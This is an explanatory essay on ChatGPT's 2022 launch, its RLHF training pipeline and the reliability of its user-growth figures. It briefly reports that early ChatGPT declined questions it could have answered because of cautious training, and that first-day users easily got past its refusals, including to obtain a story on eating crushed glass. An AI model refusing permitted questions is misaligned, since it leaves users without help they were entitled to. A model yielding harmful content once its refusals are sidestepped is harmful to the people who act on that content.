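# ChatGPT's launch and how much of its adoption RLHF explains

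## How ChatGPT was trained, and what it means for RLHF to explain its adoption

ChatGPT is a chatbot that uses a language model to hold written conversations with users. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, released it on the web on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million users by January 2023. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million people were using it each week by July 2025, and that no earlier technology had spread across the world so fast.

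OpenAI said at launch that it had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that turns people's comparisons between a model's answers into a training signal. Many people have since credited RLHF with much of the product's success. Whether they are right depends partly on what the training did and on what it would mean for a training method to explain how many people used the product.

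### From base model to chatbot

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it to predict the next token on an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and a tuned model respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, correctly produced "George W. Bush" but then ran on into the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. The tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, also named Bush, but its output looks like an answer, with two sentences on him and his terms of office.

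ChatGPT's base model came from GPT-3.5, a family of models that finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI's launch post (2022). OpenAI tuned it with the same methods as InstructGPT, its earlier line of models for following written instructions, but collected the data slightly differently. The launch post lists the training steps without formulas or dataset sizes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives both for InstructGPT, so this section uses them in place of ChatGPT's.

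OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning. Its trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and used a model's suggestions to help compose the assistant's part. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples, recast as dialogues. The model then learned to imitate the examples through training that raises the probability of each token in the example answer, given everything before it. This stage can use little data. InstructGPT's used about 13,000 prompts, and about 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and rankings for the whole project. Little of that material was conversation. Ouyang and colleagues classed 8.4% of the customer prompts in one of their datasets as chat, against 45.6% as requests to generate text.

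OpenAI then collected rankings. It took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, sampled several alternatives to it, and had trainers rank them. From such rankings a reward model, which is a second neural network, learns to predict which answers people will prefer. It reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt, which makes between 6 and 36 pairs, and trained the reward model to minimise

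$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the rejected answer, $K$ the number of answers ranked together, $D$ the set of comparisons, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ the score from a reward model with parameters $\theta$. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. A pair adds about 0.13 to the average loss if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones. The gap between two scores represents the log odds that a labeler prefers one answer to the other. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*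 (2020), which applied much the same method to summaries of Reddit posts, interprets the gap the same way. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on the gaps.

The preferences a reward model learns from are noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a reward model that fit their preferences as well as possible would be fitting judgments that often conflict.

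In the last stage the chatbot itself changes. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person rates these answers. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 unlabelled prompts here, and maximised

$$E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

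Here $\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the supervised model it started from. The first bracket is the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from that supervised model. If training has made an answer 100 times more likely, the logarithm is about 4.6 and the penalty for that answer is about 4.6β. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

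The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty keeps outputs close to the samples used to train the reward model. Further from those samples, a high score may be a poor guide to what people prefer, and a model trained to maximise it can produce answers that people dislike. A larger β keeps the chatbot closer to its starting point. The last term, weighted by γ, favours a model that still predicts ordinary text well. Ouyang and colleagues tried it because tuning had lowered their models' results on some public tests. OpenAI did not state in the launch post whether ChatGPT's training included this term.

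PPO also limits the size of each update, while the KL penalty limits how far the model can move over all the updates together. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) compares an action's probability after an update with its probability before, and clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1. If the band extends 20% either side, for example, the algorithm gains nothing by making a good token more than 20% more likely in one update. OpenAI went through several rounds of ranking, reward modelling and PPO.

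Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate one example answer, token by token. RLHF, according to Lambert, works on whole responses and trains the model on which of several is better and what to avoid. The gains came with faults, which OpenAI listed at launch. ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check facts against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered.

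### What people mean by "RLHF"

People use "RLHF" to mean at least three different things, and what ChatGPT would be without it depends on which they mean. In the narrow sense, RLHF covers the rankings, the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Without these, ChatGPT would be a GPT-3.5 model trained to imitate the trainers' conversations, which could still chat, though perhaps less well.

In a wider sense, "RLHF" means the whole tuning pipeline. OpenAI used it this way in the launch post, which says it trained ChatGPT "using Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" and starts its description of that training with supervised fine-tuning. Without that pipeline, only the base model is left. The base model differs greatly from the chatbot trained only by imitation, so a claim that is plainly true of the whole pipeline may be false of the reinforcement learning alone.

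Others have dialogue tuning in mind, meaning any training on conversations that lets a model answer over several turns. Supervised fine-tuning can do this without reinforcement learning, and RLHF does not require dialogue, as InstructGPT shows. In OpenAI's launch demonstration, both InstructGPT and ChatGPT were asked about Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the premise and wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. Both models had gone through RLHF, so their different answers do not show what RLHF does. The contrast must come from something else, such as the dialogue data, the newer base model, differences in the rankings, or luck, as this is one example that OpenAI chose.

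John Schulman and Barret Zoph, who worked on ChatGPT, described its development as "post-training". Stanford HAI's *ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training* (2025), the notice of their talk, uses the term for the whole process, including fine-tuning for conversational behaviour. This broader term avoids confusing RLHF with the whole process. Below, "RLHF" has only its narrow sense, and "dialogue tuning" and "supervised fine-tuning" are named separately.

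### The candidate causes

Possible causes of ChatGPT's adoption include RLHF, dialogue tuning, the chat interface, price, timing, and the ability of the underlying model. The interface is separable from RLHF and dialogue tuning because a company can put a chat window in front of a model with no training in dialogue, or sell a dialogue-tuned model only to programmers. ChatGPT was free during the research preview, whereas OpenAI charged developers for its models through its programming interface (API). Timing covers what the public had already seen and what rivals offered in late 2022. The ability of the underlying model means what GPT-3.5 could do before anyone tuned it for conversation.

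People close to the work explain ChatGPT's success differently. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Altman said that usability had mattered, "both the RLHF and the interface to it", and that the underlying model had not. Lambert writes that RLHF enabled ChatGPT's massive success, but also that base models determine the vast majority of a final model's potential, which tuning draws out. His two claims are compatible only if we don't assign each cause a separate share of the success. Neither man offers user data, and both have worked on the technology they credit.

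A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, attributed ChatGPT's impact to timing. The commenter argued that people had badly underestimated language models, that some product was going to correct this, probably by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, and that ChatGPT happened to be the first to do so.

### Two routes from RLHF to users

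RLHF could have brought in users by making the answers better, since people who get clear, relevant replies come back and tell their friends. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, its untuned predecessor, which is evidence that RLHF improved them. It is harder to show that better answers brought in users. The labelers were a few dozen paid contractors, who don't necessarily represent the public, and the wordiness of early ChatGPT suggests that raters can prefer answers that users don't. An improvement in ratings might also be too small for a casual visitor to notice.

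The other way RLHF could explain ChatGPT's adoption is through its effect on OpenAI's own decisions. A company may have to withdraw a public chatbot that insults people or praises atrocities, even if its average answer is good. In the launch post, OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" and counted this among the measures in place for the release. If OpenAI could keep ChatGPT open only because of RLHF, then RLHF was decisive even if most replies would have read much the same without it.

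By this second route, reducing bad answers affects the number of users only if it keeps the chatbot from being taken down. That depends on the worst answers hostile users can extract, so tests of average quality are weak evidence about it. RLHF was also not the only safeguard, since OpenAI used a separate filter, the Moderation API, to warn about or block some unsafe content. And RLHF removes embarrassing answers only where raters mark them down. When training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. People also disagree about how much bad behaviour had held earlier chatbots back. One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion called controversial statements the biggest problem of earlier attempts, and another replied that the bigger problem was that their underlying models were far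 weaker than GPT-3.5.

### What "explains" means

Suppose ChatGPT had $N$ users at some date, and would have had $N_{-C}$ users at the same date without cause $C$, given the likeliest substitute for it. Then the share of adoption that $C$ explains is

$$\frac{N - N_{-C}}{N}$$

How much of ChatGPT's adoption RLHF explains depends heavily on what OpenAI would have used instead. Without RLHF, OpenAI would probably have put more work into supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues and added a stronger filter, rather than release a raw base model. Part of the disagreement about RLHF's importance is about how well this substitute would have worked. In the Alignment Forum discussion, one side thought such a chatbot would have had a very similar effect, while the other thought the necessary data would have been much more painful to produce and the result harder to control.

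How much RLHF explains also depends on when adoption is measured. If a substitute would have arrived six months later, RLHF explains a lot of the adoption two months after launch and perhaps very little after three years. A participant in the same discussion suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. The same question applies to users.

Under this definition, the shares need not add up to 100%. For example, suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and its adoption has four causes. Replacing any one cause with its substitute multiplies the number of users by a fixed fraction, regardless of which others have been replaced.

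| Cause removed (all figures invented) | Likeliest substitute | Users left | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able underlying model | An older model | 1 million | 90% |
| Free price | A monthly fee | 2 million | 80% |
| Chat interface | A plain text box for developers | 3 million | 70% |
| RLHF | Supervised fine-tuning alone | 6 million | 40% |

The shares add up to 280% because many users needed several things at once, and each is counted under every cause they needed. Someone who would have left over either a fee or a bad interface appears in both rows. If removing any one of the four causes left no users at all, each would explain 100% and the total would be 400%.

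In the same invented example, the measured effect of RLHF depends heavily on the starting point. With all four substitutes in place, the product has 36,000 users. Adding RLHF to that version brings it to 60,000, a gain of 24,000, or about a quarter of one percent of 10 million. Removing RLHF from the finished product loses 4 million users. Both figures are correct answers to different questions. The second is the relevant one for ChatGPT, since the product did have the other causes behind it. But measured this way, RLHF can explain 40% of adoption while the other causes together explain much more than 60%.

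*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* drew a similar objection, about investment rather than users. One participant had credited ChatGPT with about $10 billion of AI investment and attributed most of that to RLHF. Another replied that if one reasoned this way about every cause, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. A later comment pointed out that only the variances have to add up to the total, not the effect sizes. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each have an effect of $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100², even though the effects sum to $1,000 billion. Large estimates can therefore be coherent, though this gives no reason to believe any particular one.

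### Trying it once and coming back

A count of ChatGPT users includes both new and returning users, and the possible causes of adoption probably affect the two groups to different degrees. Free access, a familiar chat window and news coverage can all attract new users directly. RLHF can attract them only indirectly, through answers that other people have shared or praised, because new users have not yet seen how ChatGPT answers them. Whether they return depends much more on the answers they got.

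In another hypothetical case, two chatbots each attract 10 million people in their first month, but 20% return to one and 30% to the other. A month later, the better-liked chatbot has 3 million returning users and the other has 2 million, and the gap widens if the difference in return rates persists. Early totals are therefore poor evidence of the effect of better answers, and more useful for studying the effects of price, interface, publicity and OpenAI keeping the service open.

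Some claims made for RLHF are about retention. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, a set of slides that accompanies Lambert's book, credits RLHF with making models easier to use and with a "better product", adding that "people could actually use it every day". Daily use can be measured, but showing that RLHF increased it requires a comparison with a similar chatbot that lacks RLHF. ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in 2025 don't provide that comparison. By then, as Chatterji and colleagues note, ChatGPT had run on a series of newer models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3, and had gained features such as web search, so its later retention is only weak evidence about the tuning of GPT-3.5.

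ChatGPT was not also launched without RLHF in November 2022, so the evidence for RLHF's effect on adoption comes from cases in which some of the candidate causes were present and others absent. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI offered similar GPT-3.5 models without a free chat product, which gives some evidence of how much adoption ability and tuning could produce alone. Laboratory experiments compare supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on the same base model, but they measure ratings rather than adoption. Rival chatbots, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, differed from ChatGPT in timing, tuning and their makers' willingness to risk embarrassment, often in several of these at once. Live tests on chatbot users come closest to showing what retention would have been without RLHF, though they were run on other products. Interpreting each case requires knowing which causes were missing, what stood in for them,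 and whether the outcome was a rating, a first visit, a return visit or a decision to keep the product open.

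## The launch of 30 November 2022

In late 2021 OpenAI had a project called WebGPT, a tool that searched the internet and wrote answers. Its developers liked the conversational interface enough to try a similar one with GPT-3.5. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), which draws on interviews with four OpenAI staff, traces ChatGPT to this experiment.

Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that OpenAI struggled to get GPT-3 to produce exactly what users wanted, and that one team proposed to improve it with reinforcement learning. A chatbot seemed a good place to try this because users' replies would give the software constant feedback. The team started building one in early 2022. If that is right, RLHF explains some of ChatGPT's adoption regardless of how much it improved the answers, because it was one of the reasons OpenAI built a chatbot at all.

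Better RLHF was probably not the only reason OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had discussed a chatbot before it opened its API, but hadn't thought the models were good enough. He also recalled developers chatting with the models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for testing them. In Sequoia's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’ for Your Life*, he said that GPT-3 was terrible at chat but people loved talking to it anyway. So OpenAI knew that some people wanted conversation before it had a model tuned for it. Altman said better RLHF was part of why OpenAI thought it could now build a good chatbot.

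### The testers

Most people who tried ChatGPT before its release do not seem to have used it much. OpenAI shared the prototype with about 50 friends and family members, and Liam Fedus, a researcher on the project, recalled to The Verge that about 10% of them (about five people) used it every day. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The testers were not a random sample of the public, since they knew the staff, and Nick Turley, who ran the product, emailed each of them daily to check in. Even in a random sample of 50, five daily users would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

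OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalled about 200 testers, whom OpenAI had to pay, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* from September 2026. These may have been different people from the 50. He said that anyone close to the details could find signs of demand for the product, but from further away there seemed to be none. In January 2023 he had told Kahn that testers weren't sure what to talk to it about.

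Two of his colleagues were more positive. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Fedus said that the private beta had given the team confidence, and John Schulman said that testers had liked earlier versions over several months. Their accounts and his could both be true, since a product that most testers neglect and a few use constantly would produce both impressions.

The testers matter here because they already had a free, tuned chatbot in a chat window, yet they responded differently from the public. One possible reason is that they lacked other people's examples of what to ask. Another is that OpenAI had picked its testers from among friends and people it paid, whereas a public launch let the people most likely to enjoy a chatbot find it themselves. The model had also improved in the meantime, though nobody involved has described a leap in quality just before the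 release.

### The decision to release

In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI shelved its general chatbot to work on versions for particular fields, according to a Forbes report quoted in Willison (2025). It returned to the general chatbot in November, after the specialised versions had failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI products. Kahn reports that the specialised versions also lacked suitable training data. Brockman told Kahn that releasing the general chatbot was almost a last resort.

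Many staff wanted to wait for GPT-4, which had finished training in August. OpenAI had originally planned to launch a chatbot with it, and people who had grown used to GPT-4 were no longer impressed by GPT-3.5. Others wanted something more polished. Facebook had just withdrawn its Galactica bot for generating false research, and OpenAI's own chatbot demonstration at Microsoft's Build conference earlier that year had attracted almost no interest.

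Accounts differ on who made the decision to launch. Fedus and Christina Kim, another researcher, told The Verge that Schulman cast the deciding vote with two weeks of November left. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the fortnight testing for safety problems. Altman told Stratechery that he had said "Let's do it", and he thought this was shortly after Thanksgiving, which fell on 24 November. That would have left less than a week to prepare. The longer preparation is easier to believe, because Altman was unsure of the date and remembered being on vacation around then. Schulman and Altman both favoured an early release.

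Staff had been calling the product "Chat with GPT-3.5" and shortened the name to "ChatGPT" at most a day or so before the launch. The night before the launch, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable, as a participant recalled on OpenAI's podcast (2025).

People at OpenAI have given several reasons for going ahead with the launch. In the launch post, OpenAI said it wanted feedback on problems it didn't yet know about and offered up to $500 in API credits to winners of a feedback contest. Brockman wanted to test the serving infrastructure before GPT-4 arrived. Altman worried that if OpenAI released GPT-4 and a chat interface together, the public would feel that a machine had passed the Turing test, which requires a computer to pass for a human in conversation. He preferred to introduce them in stages.

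Competition was another motive. Some team members feared that rivals would release chatbots first, according to New York Times reporting cited by The Verge, and *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, a third-anniversary retrospective, also says Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market. An email from Altman to OpenAI's board, which Willison reproduces from the court case *Musk v. Altman*, supports this indirectly. In it, on 1 October 2022, Altman proposed releasing a small language model for home computers before Stability, the company behind Stable Diffusion, or anyone else did. He argued that this would discourage similar releases and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Although the email concerns a different model, Altman wrote it privately two months before the launch, so it is better evidence of how he thought about releases than interviews given years later. Kahn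 also raises the possibility that OpenAI timed the release to help a large funding round then under way, though OpenAI called the timing a coincidence.

Releasing ChatGPT as a free research preview served most of these purposes. Feedback, load testing and a head start all required getting many users quickly, and the "research preview" label kept expectations low.

RLHF's role in the decision to launch ChatGPT concerned safety. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that ChatGPT had learned to refuse many requests through its training on human preferences. Schulman said that the team was ready to release it as long as it was more factual and safer than the models already available, and that limited evaluations suggested it was somewhat better on both. These statements give some support to the idea that RLHF explains adoption by making a public release acceptable, but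 less than they appear to. Agarwal also said that GPT-3.5 was already known to be safe enough, and that it produced all the same kinds of unwanted output they found in ChatGPT. The models Schulman compared ChatGPT with included InstructGPT, which had itself been trained with RLHF. Nobody has reported whether a chatbot with supervised fine-tuning alone would have passed the same check. In the accounts of the internal debate, staff who opposed the launch mostly feared that it would fail to impress.

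### What a user met on the first day

Anyone with an OpenAI account could use ChatGPT for free. They typed a message into a text box, read the answer, and typed another. In one sample conversation in the launch post, a user pastes in faulty code, ChatGPT asks whether it is the whole program, and the user replies "just part of it" without pasting the code again. If the model had handled only single requests, the user would have had to put the code and the clarification in one prompt.

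ChatGPT also refused questions about people or current events, saying it had no internet access, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Many refusals included the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", which raters had ranked highly but its developers had not written in. Users could easily get around the refusals. On the first day, one obtained a story about the health benefits of eating crushed glass, VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reported. Users could report bad answers from within the page and tell OpenAI when its separate content filter had blocked something harmless or missed something harmful.

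At launch, ChatGPT users could not go back to earlier conversations because the team had left out chat history to keep the project small. History was the first thing users asked for, and OpenAI added it in December (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Inside OpenAI*, 2023).

OpenAI paid the computing cost, which Altman put at "single-digit cents" per interaction. Documents that Kahn obtained showed a projected net loss of $544.5 million for 2022 on revenue of just under $30 million, so keeping ChatGPT free depended on investors' willingness to cover losses. OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023 and kept a limited free version.

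Users in Japan crashed the site within hours of the launch, while the researchers in San Francisco slept. OpenAI ran short of graphics processors and database connections, and its login system became a bottleneck. Visitors it couldn't serve saw a notice that ChatGPT was at capacity, which for a time included a short poem about the site being down. OpenAI moved some of the load to the supercomputer it used for training but was still turning users away in early 2023, according to Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023).

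These limits make the early numbers harder to explain. When the servers were full, usage depended on how many people OpenAI could serve, so a better chatbot could not have added many users, and a somewhat worse one might have filled the same servers. Altman told Stratechery that launching with the weaker model had helped, because GPT-4 would have drawn even more demand when OpenAI was already struggling to keep up.

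### What staff expected

Some employees who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, as quoted by Willison. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. The Verge describes a poll on the company's Slack in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000 and colleagues dismissed a suggestion of a million as wildly optimistic. Either there were two polls, or the person who suggested a million did not bet on it.

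Altman told Stratechery in 2025 that many colleagues had thought the launch would flop, while he had expected it to do well, though nobody had foreseen how well. This may be compatible with the betting pool, where the top guess was 100,000 users. In January 2023 Altman said he would have expected about a tenth of the attention ChatGPT received, and a tenth of a million users is 100,000. That many users in a week would have been a success for a company that had so far sold mainly to developers, so Altman could have expected a hit by OpenAI's standards and still underestimated the launch by a factor of ten.

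His posts that day are consistent with this. He predicted that language interfaces would be "a big deal" and called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations. A few weeks later, at the company's Christmas party, he told staff that the excitement would die down, according to a recollection on OpenAI's podcast.

OpenAI's preparations, which are better evidence than anyone's memory, suggest that the company as a whole expected a small launch. It released ChatGPT just before the holidays, without enough servers, and many employees outside the project, including some who worked on safety, didn't know the launch had happened. Turley has said that he would not have chosen that week had he known what would follow.

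Brockman told Stratechery that his mistake was failing to see that people would love GPT-3.5. Staff who had spent months with GPT-4 saw mainly the older model's flaws. This suggests that the public was reacting partly to abilities that OpenAI's employees had stopped noticing. It doesn't show how much the base model contributed, because the public used a tuned chatbot.

### Timing and publicity

OpenAI did little to promote ChatGPT beyond a blog post and Altman's posts on Twitter, but users publicized it themselves. Schulman told Heaven that his Twitter feed filled with screenshots in the days after the release. AIwire (2022) reported that the internet was "abuzz" with ChatGPT's songs and poems within a week, and Product Hunt's *Why ChatGPT is blowing up the web* listed rewritten lyrics, biblical verse, debugged code and answers to an MBA exam. The launch coincided with NeurIPS, a leading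 AI conference, where ChatGPT soon dominated conversation.

Tuning may explain some of the effect of this publicity, since users shared ChatGPT's answers, which tuning had shaped. Free access also contributed, because anyone who saw a screenshot could try the chatbot within minutes.

Small differences in how well examples spread can produce very large differences in the number of users. Suppose an announcement brings in 10,000 people, and each new user's posts bring in $k$ more on average, who then post in turn. When $k$ is below 1, the eventual total is

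$$\frac{10{,}000}{1-k}$$

With $k = 0.90$ the total is 100,000, and with $k = 0.99$ it is a million, so a 10% increase in the number of people each user attracts multiplies the total by ten. These numbers are invented, and ChatGPT's growth was certainly messier. But the model shows how informed people could be wrong by a factor of ten, and why it is hard to rule out a large effect of RLHF on adoption even if it improved the answers only modestly. It is equally hard to rule out a large effect from making ChatGPT free, or from anything else that affects $k$.

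The evidence that image generators helped is stronger for OpenAI's decision than for the public's response. Forbes reported that the boom around Stable Diffusion was among the reasons OpenAI revived the chatbot. For the public's response there are only hints. Kahn places ChatGPT in a wave of products with the image generators Midjourney and Lensa, and mentions a marketer with an online gallery of AI art who had ChatGPT write prompts for Midjourney within a day of the launch. Some early users evidently came from the audience for image generators, but no one has measured how many. OpenAI's demonstration at Build preceded most of the excitement about image generators, but it is weak evidence that timing was decisive, because a demonstration at a developers' conference is very different from a free website that anyone can try.

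The lack of a comparable free product is easier to establish. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had described Sparrow, a chatbot also trained with human feedback, but the public couldn't use it. OpenAI had not marketed its own earlier models to the public either. Some Reddit users were shocked that ChatGPT was free. Being first helps explain why people who wanted a chatbot went to OpenAI, but it explains less about why so many people wanted one.

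When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it planned to release GPT-4 in January 2023 but did so in March. If it had kept to its original plan, it would probably have released a chatbot a few months later with a stronger model, and Altman thinks that chatbot would have spread even faster. In that case, the November launch date explains nearly all of ChatGPT's users in the first two months but perhaps very few of those it had a year later, unless a rival had used the delay to establish itself first. The delayed chatbot would presumably also have had RLHF, so even a large effect of timing would not show how many users OpenAI would have lost without RLHF.

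## How fast ChatGPT grew, and how good the numbers are

Most accounts of ChatGPT's early growth rely on two figures, a million users in five days and 100 million in two months. The first comes from OpenAI. The second is an estimate of monthly active users by the Swiss bank UBS, which is a different measure from OpenAI's.

### A million users in five days

*How popular is ChatGPT?* (Korzekwa, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, traced the figure of one million users to a single tweet by Altman. Korzekwa saw no strong reason to doubt the tweet, but noted that it was imprecise and came from someone with an incentive to promote a product. Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, later reported more exactly that ChatGPT had more than one million registered users by 5 December 2022. Their report is better evidence than the tweet because they had the company's usage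 data, though it still comes from inside OpenAI.

Outside estimates are at least compatible with the figure of a million accounts. *ChatGPT's First Birthday is November 30*, a review by the web traffic firm Similarweb, estimates that the site had 153,000 visits on launch day and 15.5 million by the end of the first week. That would be about 15 visits per account, which is high for a new product, but some visitors never registered, and others presumably came back several times because the site was full.

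A registered user has created an account, but may have asked one question and never returned. A count of registered users is therefore comparable to other counts of registrations, such as sign-ups for GPT-3, but not to counts of active users.

### 100 million users in January 2023

UBS published its estimate on 1 February 2023. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, a Reuters report in The Star, gives 100 million monthly active users in January and an average of about 13 million unique visitors a day, more than double December's level. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) adds from the bank's note that January had 123 million unique visitors, up 116% from December, which implies about 57 million in December (123 ÷ 2.16).

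UBS took its traffic data from Similarweb, which, as far as anyone has reported, had no access to OpenAI's own records. *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, an article by Carr on Similarweb's site, carries a disclaimer that the firm's data come from third parties and include estimates and extrapolations.

Estimating monthly visitors from daily ones requires knowing how often the same people return. With 13 million visitors a day, January's total could be anywhere from 13 million, if the same people came every day, to 403 million, if nobody came twice. The estimate of 123 million implies that the average visitor used the site on about three days of the month. Some people only discovered ChatGPT in late January, so this doesn't mean that they were losing interest, but it does suggest that many of the 100 million were trying the chatbot out rather than relying on it.

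The estimate could be wrong in several ways. Someone who used ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop may count as two visitors. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in OpenAI's own data on people without accounts, where someone who clears their browser's cookies counts as a new user. People who saw a notice that the site was full, or who left at the login page, count as visitors without having used the chatbot. Two people sharing a computer may count as one. An error in Similarweb's extrapolation from its sample would scale the whole figure up or down.

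Some reports also confused visits with visitors. Wodecki cites Similarweb for 266 million "total users" since the launch, but in Similarweb's review 266 million is the number of visits in December. Korzekwa had seen claims that the 100 million figure was too high because it was derived from total visits, but he found no source that had derived it that way. That mistake is unlikely, since Wodecki reports that UBS had a separate figure for unique visitors.

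OpenAI's later numbers allow a rough check. Similarweb estimated 140.7 million unique visitors to the website in October 2023. By the end of November, according to Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users with accounts. A month's users can't be fewer than a week's, so Similarweb's October figure was probably no more than about 40% too high. If it overstated January's visitors by the same proportion, the true number was at least 87 million. This minimum is uncertain, because OpenAI's count includes people who used only the mobile apps, and because overload notices were more of a problem in January. Still, the UBS estimate is unlikely to have been several times too high.

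### Whether it was a record

The UBS analysts wrote that they "cannot recall a faster ramp in a consumer internet app" in 20 years. *The A.I. revolution is here* (Bove, 2023) quotes them and gives their comparisons. TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million monthly users, and Instagram took about two and a half years. The Reuters report restated the analysts' recollection as fact, calling ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

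Korzekwa looked for counterexamples and found one in Pokémon GO, a mobile game released in 2016. It reached 100 million downloads in 27 days, while ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million users. Downloads overstate users, since some people never open an app they download, but ChatGPT took more than twice as long. The gap remained after he adjusted for growth in the number of internet users. Korzekwa spent only a day or two on the research and expected to have made some mistakes, but only a large one would reverse this result.

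Threads, the social network Meta launched in July 2023, is another exception. Happy Mag's *ChatGPT just hit 1 billion monthly users* reports that Threads reached 100 million sign-ups faster than ChatGPT reached 100 million users, largely because people with Instagram accounts could join in one click. This comparison also sets sign-ups against active users, which favours Threads.

Pokémon GO and Threads also grew very fast, but Pokémon GO had a famous brand and months of press coverage before its release, and Threads had Instagram's users. Very fast growth is therefore not in itself evidence that a product is well tuned or works well. ChatGPT is unusual because it had none of these advantages. Korzekwa found no news article that mentioned it before the launch. That is a reason to look for the explanation in the product and in what users told one another about it, but the product includes the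 underlying model, the tuning, the chat window and the price.

### OpenAI's weekly counts

OpenAI's announced weekly user counts start in November 2023. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (IT之家, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, lists most of them. The table adds a figure for July 2026 that Hess (2026) reported from internal company data in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*. The last column divides each increase by the time it took.

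| Date | Weekly users | Added per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
| August 2024 | 200 million | about 11 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million | about 25 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | about 50 million |
| End of July 2025 | 700 million | about 50 million |
| Early October 2025 | 800 million | about 45 million |
| Late February 2026 | over 900 million | about 20 million |
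| Late July 2026 | almost 1 billion | about 20 million |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | about 100 million |
| Early December 2026 | over 1.2 billion | unknown |

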